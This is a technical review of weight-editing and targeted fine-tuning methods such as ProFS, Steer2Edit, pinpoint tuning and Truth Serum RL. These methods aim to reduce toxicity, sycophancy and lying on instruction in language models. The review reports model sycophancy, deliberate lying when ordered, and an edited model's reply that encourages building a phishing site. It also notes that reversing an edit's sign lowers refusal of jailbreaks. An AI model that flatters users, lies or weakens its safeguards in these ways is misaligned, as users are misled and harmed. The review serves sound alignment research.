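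Uppaal and colleagues repeated the test on four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, again using 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO, which they trained with LoRA. They report that ProFS was "almost always more effective in reducing toxicity". The ProFS edit raised or lowered each model's average score on seven reading and reasoning tests by less than 0.7 points. For Mistral-7B, ProFS lowered the average from 64.2 to 63.6, while DPO raised it to 65.3.

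One experiment compared ProFS and DPO on a task beyond toxicity. The researchers applied each method to Mistral-7B using 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. GPT-4o mini then compared each resulting model's answers with those of the original. ProFS won 78.2% of these comparisons and DPO won 74.1%.

This is the closest ProFS comes to replacing general preference training, but the test was easy. The original Mistral-7B had learned only to predict text, so almost any change that favours proper answers should improve on it, and 500 pairs is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in a recipe such as Tülu 3. An edit that only deletes can't teach the model to write like GPT-4, so its gain presumably comes from suppressing bad habits that the rejected answers share. Uppaal and colleagues present as a refusal the edited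 model's reply to a request for help with a phishing website. The reply starts with a claim that this can't be done, then adds "but you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed".

A larger study of methods that need no training did not test ProFS, so it provides no independent check. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (April 2026), Si, Li and colleagues surveyed 27 such methods, of which only ProFS edits weights. They left it out of their experiments because it mainly targets toxic content, which they considered outside their focus on safety. Their results for what they call internal-level methods all come from activation steering, so the side effects they found there are not evidence about ProFS.

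### Why wrong labels don't matter to ProFS

People who label preference data make mistakes and disagree with one another. To imitate this, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels on some of the 500 pairs, so that the toxic text counted as the preferred one. With half the labels swapped, GPT-2 medium had a toxicity of 51.4% after DPO, slightly worse than with no training. After ProFS, its toxicity was 28.2%, almost the same as when ProFS used correct labels.

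The reason is a simple piece of algebra. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two vectors of pair $i$ before centring, and let $Q=I-\mu\mu^{\top}/\|\mu\|^2$ be the matrix that removes the component along $\mu$. The directions that ProFS removes are the top eigenvectors of

$$T^{\top}T=Q\Big(\sum_i d_id_i^{\top}\Big)Q.$$

Swapping the labels of a pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$. But $(-d_i)(-d_i)^{\top}=d_id_i^{\top}$, so the sum is the same and the eigenvectors are too.

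Suppose four pairs all have the difference $(3,4)$, and someone swaps two of them. The average difference is now zero, so a method that relies on the average has nothing to work with. The sum of products is still

$$4\begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix},$$

and its top eigenvector is still $(0.6,0.8)$.

This holds exactly only if $\mu$ stays fixed. ProFS computes $\mu$ from the texts labelled harmless, so swapping labels changes it slightly, which may explain some of the small rise in toxicity. The effect should be minor because the average toxic and harmless vectors point in nearly the same direction.

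The drawback of this robustness is that ProFS ignores which text in each pair is labeled as preferred. Uppaal and colleagues note that swapping every label produces the same edit as swapping none, so a developer who reversed the whole dataset to make a model more toxic would get a less toxic one. ProFS finds the axis on which the two texts of a pair differ and removes it, regardless of which end people prefer. In the two-dimensional example, it turns $(-5,0)$ into $(-3.2,2.4)$, deleting the overlap with $v$ just as it did for $(5,0)$.

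Removing the axis does little harm for toxicity, because the opposite of an insult is mostly ordinary text. It could do much more harm for sycophancy. If one end of the axis is agreeing with the user and the other is correcting the user, removing it might weaken both. A developer who wants a chatbot to correct false claims more often needs an edit that pushes the model toward correcting the user.

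Swapped labels are also only one kind of bad data. When neither text in a pair is toxic, as in the one about netball, the difference between them has nothing to do with toxicity. Enough pairs like that could put the wrong directions at the top of the list, and the algebra does not prevent this.

### Is ProFS a single step of DPO?

Uppaal and colleagues go further and describe ProFS as a "denoised version of a single DPO step". Their argument uses a much simplified model, in which a single matrix $W$ connects a state $x$ to the next token $y$:

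$$\pi_W(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp(e_y\cdot Wx).$$

The first step of gradient descent on the DPO loss then changes $W$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i\Big(e_{w,i}\,x_{w,i}^{\top}-e_{l,i}\,x_{l,i}^{\top}\Big),$$

where $x_{w,i}$ and $x_{l,i}$ are the states for the preferred and rejected texts of pair $i$, and $e_{w,i}$ and $e_{l,i}$ are the output vectors of the tokens that follow them. The rejected states contain the toxic part, so the sum contains it as well, mixed with $\mu$, context and noise. DPO needs many pairs for the noise to average out. A singular value decomposition picks out the shared directions from far fewer.

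The formula leaves out the many layers and nonlinear steps between an MLP matrix and the output in a real transformer, and the many steps DPO takes, each from a different starting point. It also omits the terms that make the probabilities add up to one. These generally cancel only if the two states are the same, but the argument depends on the states being different. Finally, the toxic part appears on the input side of $W$, while ProFS removes it from the output side.

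The clearest limit of the analogy between ProFS and DPO is that swapping the preferred and rejected labels in every pair reverses the DPO step but leaves the ProFS edit unchanged. At most, then, the two methods act along the same axis.

Uppaal and colleagues computed the first DPO gradients for GPT-2's MLP matrices from 8, 32 and 128 pairs. A substantial share of each gradient lay within the directions that ProFS removes, more than for a random matrix. This share grew with the number of pairs and was larger in later layers. Over a full run, both DPO and ProFS also made toxic tokens less likely and common ones more likely, with each layer adding to the effect. The two methods evidently change overlapping parts of the model, although the resulting levels of toxicity are quite different.

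### Pushing away from toxicity

In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) use paired classes of text, toxic and harmless, to compute an edit that has a direction. They train a linear probe on the model's last-layer activations to tell the two classes apart. The probe does this with about 90% accuracy and gives a toxic direction $p$.

The edit changes the gate matrix of each MLP layer, which has one row per neuron. The larger the dot product of a row $g$ with the incoming vector $x$, the more active the neuron. In Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues select the 16,384 rows, out of 352,256, that point most nearly opposite to $p$. These neurons should be the least active on toxic text. The researchers then add a multiple of $p$ to each row, so that

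$$(g+\alpha p)\cdot x=g\cdot x+\alpha\,(p\cdot x).$$

The extra term is large when the text is toxic, so neurons that would otherwise be inactive switch on and move the residual stream away from toxicity. When $x$ is nearly perpendicular to $p$, the extra term is close to zero. Wang and colleagues found this was roughly true for the ordinary tasks they checked, including mathematics questions.

They also ran DPO on the same model.

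| Version of Llama-2-7B | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Average of four ability tests | Perplexity | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 | – |
| DPO | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 6.67 | 6.9 hours |
| Edit | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 | 0.5 hours |

The edit beat DPO narrowly on RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark that Uppaal and colleagues also used, and by a wide margin on ToxiGen, which tests for less explicit hate speech. But DPO preserved the model's abilities slightly better.

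DPO looks far stronger here than in the ProFS experiments. It cut toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by more than four fifths, compared with about a quarter in GPT-2 medium. The models and classifiers differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the result of a comparison with DPO depends heavily on how the researchers set DPO up.

Choosing the right rows did not help consistently. When Wang and colleagues added $p$ to randomly chosen rows instead, toxicity still fell to 15.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, but only to 74.5 on ToxiGen. The direction of the change mattered. An edit computed from 500 responses to jailbreak prompts raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on jailbreaks from 64.6% to 77.4%, while the same edit with its sign reversed lowered it to 49.5%.

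The method also worked on Llama-2-70B, where toxicity fell from 43.5 to 11.8 on RealToxicityPrompts but only from 84.2 to 67.7 on ToxiGen. That test did not include DPO.

### Editing each component by a different amount

ProFS removes its directions completely from every matrix it edits. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead decide separately for each attention head and MLP neuron how much to change and in which direction. They begin with a steering vector, which is the average difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Let $v$ be that vector scaled to length 1, and let $\bar h_i$ be the average input to component $i$, which has weights $W_i$. The score

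$$g_i=\cos(v,\;W_i\bar h_i)$$

is positive if the component usually pushes towards the behaviour and negative if it pushes against it. The edit is

$$\Delta W_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\|W_i^{\top}v\|}\,vv^{\top}W_i.$$

With a single direction, ProFS changes the weights by $-vv^{\top}W$, so this edit is the same operation with an adjustable strength and sign. The strength $\lambda_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$. It is zero for components with weak scores and grows steadily once the score passes a threshold, so the edit strengthens helpful components, weakens opposing ones, and leaves most unchanged.

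With the threshold, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 88% of harmful requests disguised by two kinds of jailbreak. When Sun and colleagues dropped the threshold and edited every component, the model refused almost none of these requests and lost most of its ability on ordinary tasks.

At equal performance on ordinary tasks, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on refusing jailbreaks and 9.8% on truthfulness. Sun and colleagues also compared the edits with fine-tuning the models to imitate only the good answers among the examples used to compute $v$. Full fine-tuning raised the refusal rate but often made the models refuse harmless requests too, while LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, had little effect. They didn't test preference training such as DPO, which would also have learned from the bad answers, so these results don't show how well DPO would have done.

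For safety and truthfulness, the best edits mainly changed a few attention heads. ProFS doesn't edit attention heads, so it may miss much of what produces these behaviours.

### Disobeying orders to lie

The newest of these methods needs only pairs of instructions, without example answers. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 25 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and asked the model to answer each one falsely and then truthfully. They wanted to find weights that matter mainly when the model is reading an instruction to say something false.

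Every weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies one number in the layer's input, which the researchers call channel $j$. They measure how active each channel is on average under the false instructions, $n_j^F$, and under the truthful ones, $n_j^T$. The score of a weight is

$$s_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\big(0.27\,n_j^F-0.73\,n_j^T\big).$$

With the two constants, a score is positive only if the channel is at least about 2.7 times as active when the model is ordered to lie. For example, the bracket equals 0.89 if the channel's activity is 6 under those orders and 1 otherwise, but −0.19 if the figures are 2 and 1.

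The edit multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each attention and MLP matrix by a single factor. A validation set determines the factor, which can shrink the weights, set them to zero or reverse their sign. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights belonged to channels with a positive contrast, and editing those alone worked as well as editing the full 4% on the main honesty benchmark.

The researchers tested the method on five chat models of up to 8 billion parameters. They counted an answer as honest if it matched what the model said when asked the question plainly. For sexism, they computed a separate edit from 25 questions about gender, each with an instruction to answer in a sexist or a fair way.

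| Average over five models | Honest answers, Liars' Bench | Honest answers, AI Liar | Sexist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.0% | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Prompt asking for honesty or fairness | 77.4% | 53.8% | 30.2% |
| Activation steering | 78.7% | 74.8% | 50.9% |
| Edit | 84.9% | 79.4% | 24.3% |
| Edit and fairness prompt | – | – | 11.9% |

The gain in honesty varied widely between models. On Liars' Bench, Llama-3.1-8B went from 31.0% honest answers to 87.7%, while Falcon3-3B, which already resisted most orders to lie, went from 80.9% to 90.8%. The edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant on three of the five models. On sexism, the edit and a prompt together did much better than either alone, which suggests that developers needn't choose between them.

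The edit against lying changes obedience more than honesty. Edits computed from requests for fiction or for innocent mistakes reduced lying by about 22 and 18 percentage points, more than the 13.5 points from the edit computed from explicit orders to lie. The edit against sexism, computed without any prompts about lying, also made Llama more honest under orders to lie. In scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no order, the lying edit made no difference. A sycophantic chatbot is not under orders to lie either, so correcting it would take a separate edit.

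This also explains why the edit made four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, as in fiction or role-play. The models usually corrected the false statement instead of refusing. The honesty edits also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama. Scores on a test of following formatting instructions fell by 6.2 points on average and by 12 in the worst case. In conversations of several turns, two of four models were less honest after the edit than before.

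The edit still works on larger models, but there is less reason to use it there. On Qwen2.5-32B, it raised the share of honest answers on Liars' Bench by 75.5 points. On the larger OLMo-2 models, a prompt asking for honesty beat it by 9 to 17 points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues think the edit is most useful when someone other than the developer controls the prompt and could delete that instruction.

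The researchers did not compare the edit with fine-tuning, on the grounds that training needs labelled answers and gradients and so requires a different level of resources. It is therefore unclear whether a few hundred preference pairs would have worked better, particularly on fiction. A preference dataset can include requests for stories, with the story as the preferred answer, and so teach the model when a false statement is acceptable. The 25 pairs used to compute the edit include no such examples. The researchers suggest adding more varied examples of acceptable behaviour to the edit's data, which would make it more like training data.

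## Is it better to train the whole model or only the responsible parts?

Researchers have tried both kinds of training on sycophancy. Training only the responsible attention heads can reduce it as much as training the whole model, and it did far less damage to some models. But training randomly chosen heads gave most of the same improvement, and in a 2026 comparison the narrow fix largely failed once the instructions in the prompt changed. None of these studies compared its method with RLHF.

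### Why preference training can reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more with false claims, starting from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with a user's false claim, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing and its correcting answers. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

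$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correcting one, and $\beta=0.1$. A model that agreed 40% of the time would then agree 64% of the time. A model that had learned the answer well and agreed only 1% of the time would then agree 2.7% of the time. The same faulty reward therefore does the most harm on questions where the model's answers were already inconsistent.

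Raters can create this gap in reward only when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, and how strongly they prefer an answer matters as well as which one they prefer. If 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in each of nine such pairs, but 99% choose the correcting answer in the tenth pair, the average log-odds slightly favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreeing with a misleading user over correcting them. For each factual question, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

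They also conjecture that the gap is larger when the person who asked the question rates the answer, since that person may share the misconception. The thumbs-up data behind the GPT-4o rollback came from users rating answers to their own questions. They propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim, and they prove that this is the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising. However, they did not train a model with the penalty, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

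Biased raters can't be the whole explanation, though. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured the effect of misleading hints at successive training stages of two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The effect grew between the DPO model and the final model in 12 of 13 comparisons, even though the last stage rewards answers that a program can check. They also fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no misleading hints. In chat format, the resulting model followed misleading hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

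The base model already followed hints in plain text, so the 200 examples presumably brought out an existing tendency. Much of this tendency depends on a few attention heads. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads to the outputs they gave without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The same heads had only a modest effect on free-form answers. Still, if a failure depends on so few heads, it's reasonable to try training only those.

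### Training only the selected heads

Supervised Pinpoint Tuning, published in 2024, was the first prominent attempt to train only the responsible parts. Chen, Huang and colleagues ranked attention heads by path patching and selected the top 32 in models of 7 billion parameters, 64 at 13 billion and 192 at 70 billion. They then fine-tuned only the matrices of those heads. In Llama-2-13B, the heads near the top of the ranking gave the user's objection about three times as much attention as other heads.

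The training conversations all contained an objection such as "Are you sure?" The model stood by its first answer if that answer was right, and apologised and corrected it if it was wrong. A model trained only on conversations where its first answer was right could learn never to back down. The researchers used the same data to fine-tune the whole model.

| Llama-2-13B | Doesn't apologise for a correct answer | Keeps the correct answer | StrategyQA (reasoning) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
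|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 18.9% | 64.2% | 33.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.6% | 84.1% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| LoRA, whole model | 70.0% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 37.9% |
| 64 selected heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 35.5% |
| LoRA, 64 selected heads | 86.3% | 86.2% | 66.7% | 36.9% |
| 64 random heads | 60.1% | 74.1% | – | – |

Full fine-tuning looks better in this table than it was, because it cut the accuracy of the model's first answers from 49.0% to 34.3%. The model kept most of its correct answers after the objection, but it had far fewer of them to keep. Its final accuracy was 32.1%, hardly above the original model's 30.3%, while the model with 64 trained heads reached 47.6%.

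Chen and colleagues claim that pinpoint tuning has little or no effect on general ability, and their tests mostly support this. The largest loss on the Llama-2 models was 2.4 points, on writing code. Full fine-tuning did much worse, especially on Mistral-7B, whose StrategyQA score fell from 65.8% to 8.2%, whereas pinpoint tuning left it at 66.7%. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, so a score of 8.2%, far below chance, suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form.

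Choosing the right heads may not be what protected the model. LoRA on the whole network preserved reasoning and arithmetic just as well. Training random heads also achieved about four fifths of the improvement in keeping correct answers, so selecting heads by path patching added roughly 13 points. That gain is real but modest for a method whose appeal is finding the responsible parts.

Some of the damage from full fine-tuning may also have come from too high a learning rate. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models at a tenth of the learning rate they used for Llama, arithmetic scores fell by less than a point, compared with about 1.4 points under pinpoint tuning. Qwen differs from Llama in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the learning rate was responsible, but it makes the Llama and Mistral results weaker evidence against whole-model training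 in general.

Pinpoint tuning was faster than full fine-tuning, processing 9.7 examples a second on Llama-2-13B compared with 2.8. It also combined well with other fixes. When the researchers averaged the weight changes from a sycophancy run and a separate arithmetic run, the merged model kept all of the improvement in sycophancy and about two thirds of the improvement in arithmetic.

The improvement did not carry over to a different kind of sycophancy. On survey questions where the user states an opinion, pinpoint tuning reduced how often Llama-2-13B chose the user's view from 85.7% to 84.0% for research on language processing, from 95.0% to 94.1% for philosophy, and from 70.1% to 66.3% for politics. Full fine-tuning gave similar results.

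### Training 3% of the neurons

Chen and colleagues left the MLP layers frozen. When they trained one MLP along with the 64 heads, the accuracy of the model's first answers dropped by more than three points. However, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained only MLP weights in *A Few Bad Neurons*.

The researchers used Google's Gemini to write sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the same questions, then trained a linear probe on sparse autoencoder features to distinguish them. The probe used features from nine layers in Gemma-2-2B and eleven in Gemma-2-9B. They then converted the probe's weights into a score for each neuron, which the paper defines as a number that an MLP reads and writes. The highest-scoring neurons, which together accounted for 20% of the total score, were 3.2% of the neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger. The researchers fine-tuned the models on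 non-sycophantic answers to leading questions, using a mask to set the gradient to zero for all weights except those of the selected neurons.

The tables below compare this with pinpoint tuning of 48 heads and with synthetic data, an older method that fine-tunes a model on questions with random user opinions attached. The last column shows a variant that selects neurons with a probe on raw activations, without the autoencoder. Higher scores mean more sycophancy in every row except the neutral one.

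| Gemma-2-2B | Original | Synthetic data | Pinpoint tuning | Neurons, autoencoder | Neurons, raw probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with user over a friend | −0.28 | −1.82 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Mirrors user's position | 4.39 | −0.36 | 4.34 | 2.68 | 2.35 |
| Favours user's own ideas | 0.53 | −0.74 | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Accepts delusions | 2.90 | 3.52 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| Open-ended, sycophantic | 37.0% | 48.2% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
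| Open-ended, neutral | 69.2% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 53.9% |
| Language research survey | 91.3% | 49.3% | 89.8% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Politics survey | 50.2% | 49.1% | 50.1% | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Philosophy survey | 90.4% | 79.7% | 90.4% | 50.2% | 54.0% |

| Gemma-2-9B | Original | Synthetic data | Pinpoint tuning | Neurons, autoencoder | Neurons, raw probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with user over a friend | 1.21 | −0.89 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
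| Mirrors user's position | 4.25 | 5.22 | 3.64 | 1.80 | 1.51 |
| Favours user's own ideas | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Accepts delusions | 3.00 | 3.55 | 2.30 | 3.43 | 2.20 |
| Open-ended, sycophantic | 33.3% | 40.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 29.6% |
| Open-ended, neutral | 69.2% | 46.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Language research survey | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 83.4% | 79.9% |
| Politics survey | 74.2% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 86.1% | 92.2% |
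| Philosophy survey | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 60.8% | 69.6% |

The smaller model's best result is the drop from about 90% to 50% on two of the surveys. But on the politics survey it went from 50% to 80%, so it began to side with users where it hadn't before. The larger model got worse on politics too. These politics results don't fit the abstract, which lists that survey among the benchmarks where the method "matches or exceeds state-of-the-art performance".

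A score of 50% is also ambiguous, because a model could get about half by ignoring the user's opinion or by always giving the same letter. O'Brien and colleagues report no test of general ability, which might have distinguished the two, and they warn that training so few neurons can easily make a model forget what it knew. The open-ended results are weak evidence either way because the test has only 53 questions. The percentages fit a split of 27 and 26, so a change from 33.3% to 44.4% is a difference of three questions.

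The tables also don't show that the selected neurons were the right ones. The raw probe did about as well as the autoencoder, and better on most rows for the larger model. The researchers didn't train a random 3% of neurons for comparison or fine-tune the whole model on their own dataset, so their results can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of choosing those neurons.

### Reinforcement learning without labels

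*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, August 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning that needs neither human ratings nor correct answers. The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule devised for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

For each true-or-false question, with a user pressing the wrong answer, the model writes 64 responses. Each gives an answer and predicts what share of people would answer "true". Let $\bar x$ be the actual shares among the 64 responses, $y_i$ the shares that response $i$ predicted, and $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of all the predictions for answer $k$. A response that gives answer $k$ receives

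$$r_i=\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}-\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar x\,\|\,y_i).$$

The first term rewards an answer for being more common than the group predicted, and the second penalises a bad prediction. Suppose 60% of the responses are "false", but each predicted that only 45% would be. The first term gives "false" a score of $\log(0.60/0.45)\approx0.29$ and "true" a score of $\log(0.40/0.55)\approx-0.32$. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so training pushes the model towards "false" even when "true" is correct.

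Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large group and under idealised assumptions, a model receives less reward on average for repeating the user's view than for reporting its own. They don't prove that training would produce a model that reports its own view. The reward also favours what the model believes even when it is wrong, so it would preserve the model's errors.

They trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. Adding the user's statement changed 23% of answers before training and 4% after, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. They then compared this with methods that learn from the correct answers, including SMART, which trains on reasoning paths found by a search. Every method used LoRA, and they ran every test with both a plain prompt and one that also asked for a prediction.

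| Method | Flips, plain prompt | Accuracy under pressure | Flips, prediction prompt | Accuracy under pressure | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Serum | 4% | +13 points | 7% | +20 points | 9.37 |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | +17 | 2% | +22 | 6.85 |
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 | 2% | +22 | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 | 19% | −12 | 0.11 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 | 16% | +14 | 1.10, plus search |

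None of these rewards is human feedback, and no method in the table uses a reward model trained on preferences, so the result can't show how RLHF would have compared with pinpoint tuning. It does show that reinforcement learning can reduce sycophancy when the reward doesn't favour agreement.

The most direct evidence on whole-model training comes from comparing synthetic data with pinpoint tuning. Both used the same 1,600 examples, but the synthetic-data run trained all 576 attention heads and pinpoint tuning trained only 32. Under the plain prompt, which both used in training, they differed by two flips in 100. Under the other prompt, the model with 32 trained heads lost accuracy even when no user was pressing it, while the model with all heads trained improved. Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that tuning so few heads on a single format taught behaviour that didn't transfer. Each method ran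 only once, and the learning rates differed, so a repeat could change these results.

The selected heads seem to matter for the behaviour. When the researchers set the output of all 32 to zero as a control, the sycophantic answer's share of the score was 0.43, compared with 0.59 when they zeroed 32 random heads. But they didn't train the 32 random heads, and in the 2024 study training random heads worked nearly as well as training selected ones.

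Truth Serum training took about 80 times as much compute as pinpoint tuning, because the model has to write 64 responses for each question. The run took more than six hours on Llama-3.2-3B, which is about the same size as SmolLM3, while pinpoint tuning of SmolLM3 took under two minutes, not counting the search for heads. With Truth Serum, the developer doesn't have to collect 800 true-or-false labels. That isn't worth the extra compute for questions with known answers, but it makes more sense where nobody has the answers, provided the model's own beliefs are mostly correct.

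The benefit also varied between models. The Truth Serum did not significantly reduce flips on true-or-false questions for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B. But all five models tested held out longer under repeated pressure in conversations, three of them significantly.

All the user statements in the true-or-false set support the wrong answer, so the test can't show whether the model still accepts a true correction.

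### Why pinpoint tuning succeeded in one study and failed in the other

In the August study, pinpoint tuning cut flips from 24% to 3%. In the January study, it left Gemma-2-2B's results on the three surveys almost unchanged, at 89.8%, 50.1% and 90.4%. The findings most likely differ because the two studies measured different things.

| | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | SmolLM3, 3B |
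| Heads trained | 48 | 32 |
| Training data | Objections to earlier answers, generated with a 7B Llama model | True-or-false questions with a user's false claim |
| Test | Opinion surveys and advice | New questions of the same kind |

Mytsyk and colleagues tested the model on the kind of question they had trained it on, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained it to withstand objections and then tested whether it echoed opinions. Chen, Huang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that pinpoint tuning barely changed the same three survey scores, so the January result largely agrees with the original paper. It also fits Yao and colleagues' finding that backing down and deferring to a stated claim are partly separate behaviours.

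Pinpoint tuning may also have hardly changed the models in the January run, since both Gemma models scored exactly the same on the open-ended questions before and after it. This may be because the conversations came from another model, or because the researchers chose the number of heads based on results from Llama-2-13B. Running pinpoint tuning on the January study's own data would help to separate these explanations, but O'Brien and colleagues used that data only for their neuron method.

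Both results and the failure under a changed prompt in August are consistent with a method that works on the format it was trained on but not far beyond it.

### When training moves the behaviour

These targeted methods all choose the components before training begins, and training can make that choice out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging sentiment, and remapped the important components at each step. The map changed substantially, even for a task the model already did well. Attention components shifted much more than MLP components. A method that freezes everything outside the first map may therefore freeze weights that the model would have come to rely on if all of them had been trained.

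This worry is more serious for pinpoint tuning, which trains attention heads, than for the neuron method. However, the study didn't test sycophancy, which pinpoint tuning can reduce.

Experiments by Gupta and colleagues raise a related doubt. They copied the query and output weights of the hint-following heads from base models into the finished ones, and the finished models followed hints about as often as before. Later training had therefore made its changes mainly outside those weights, which pinpoint tuning adjusts in many newer models. When they swapped attention patterns between the DPO and final versions of two models, in six layers below those heads, the swap transferred 61% to 73% of the difference in how strongly a user's suggested answer influenced the models.

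They also tried turning down attention to the hint, without any training. In Gemma-2-2B, cutting that attention to a tenth removed 75% of the extra wrong answers that false hints caused, but also 76% of the extra right answers that true hints gave. Training has an advantage here because its examples can show the model when the user is right. The 2024 conversations did this by including first answers that deserved correction, but the true-or-false questions of August 2026 did not.

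## Does knowing where a behaviour sits tell you where to edit?

Knowing where a behaviour sits usually doesn't tell you where to edit if you only want to change a model's answers. Researchers have changed what models state as fact, and made models more truthful, by editing places their searches had not picked out. Random places sometimes worked as well as chosen ones. Location seems to matter more when the aim is to erase something so thoroughly that later training can't bring it back. The searches may also have examined the wrong units, because attention heads and neurons tend to serve several functions.

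### The 2023 test on stored facts

The causal tracing experiments behind ROME suggested editing a fact at the layer that holds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this rule one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, which is the share of the right answer's lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They then used ROME to install a false answer at each of nine layers in turn and recorded how much the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

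Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work best. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Regressions gave similar results.

| Predictor of edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

For anyone who already knows which layer ROME edited, the tracing result adds almost nothing.

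The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation presumably comes from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues measured success on paraphrases and on related subjects, where scores had more room to vary, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL, another dataset or another localisation method. They also tried fine-tuning instead of ROME, and tasks such as suppressing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

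Tracing helped most clearly in a task designed to resemble it, in which researchers fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite noise in the subject's tokens. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

### Why the wrong layer can work

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing where a model carries a fact while it processes a prompt does not show where an edit would best alter the output. The best place to edit can be somewhere else, because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

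Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for "Seattle". If an edit at layer 6 adds 8 to the score for "Paris", the model answers "Paris", even though the layers that raise the score for "Seattle" work as before. Hase and colleagues offer this idea as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find it somewhat puzzling, since later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones.

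This could also explain why FORGE's projection method worked in Qwen2.5-3B while editing what seemed to be the wrong layers.

Tracing did help editors more broadly, by drawing attention to MLP layers and to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that this also holds for diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In two diffusion models and two matching left-to-right models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best in roughly that region. The two ranges overlapped but weren't identical, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying edits and measuring the results.

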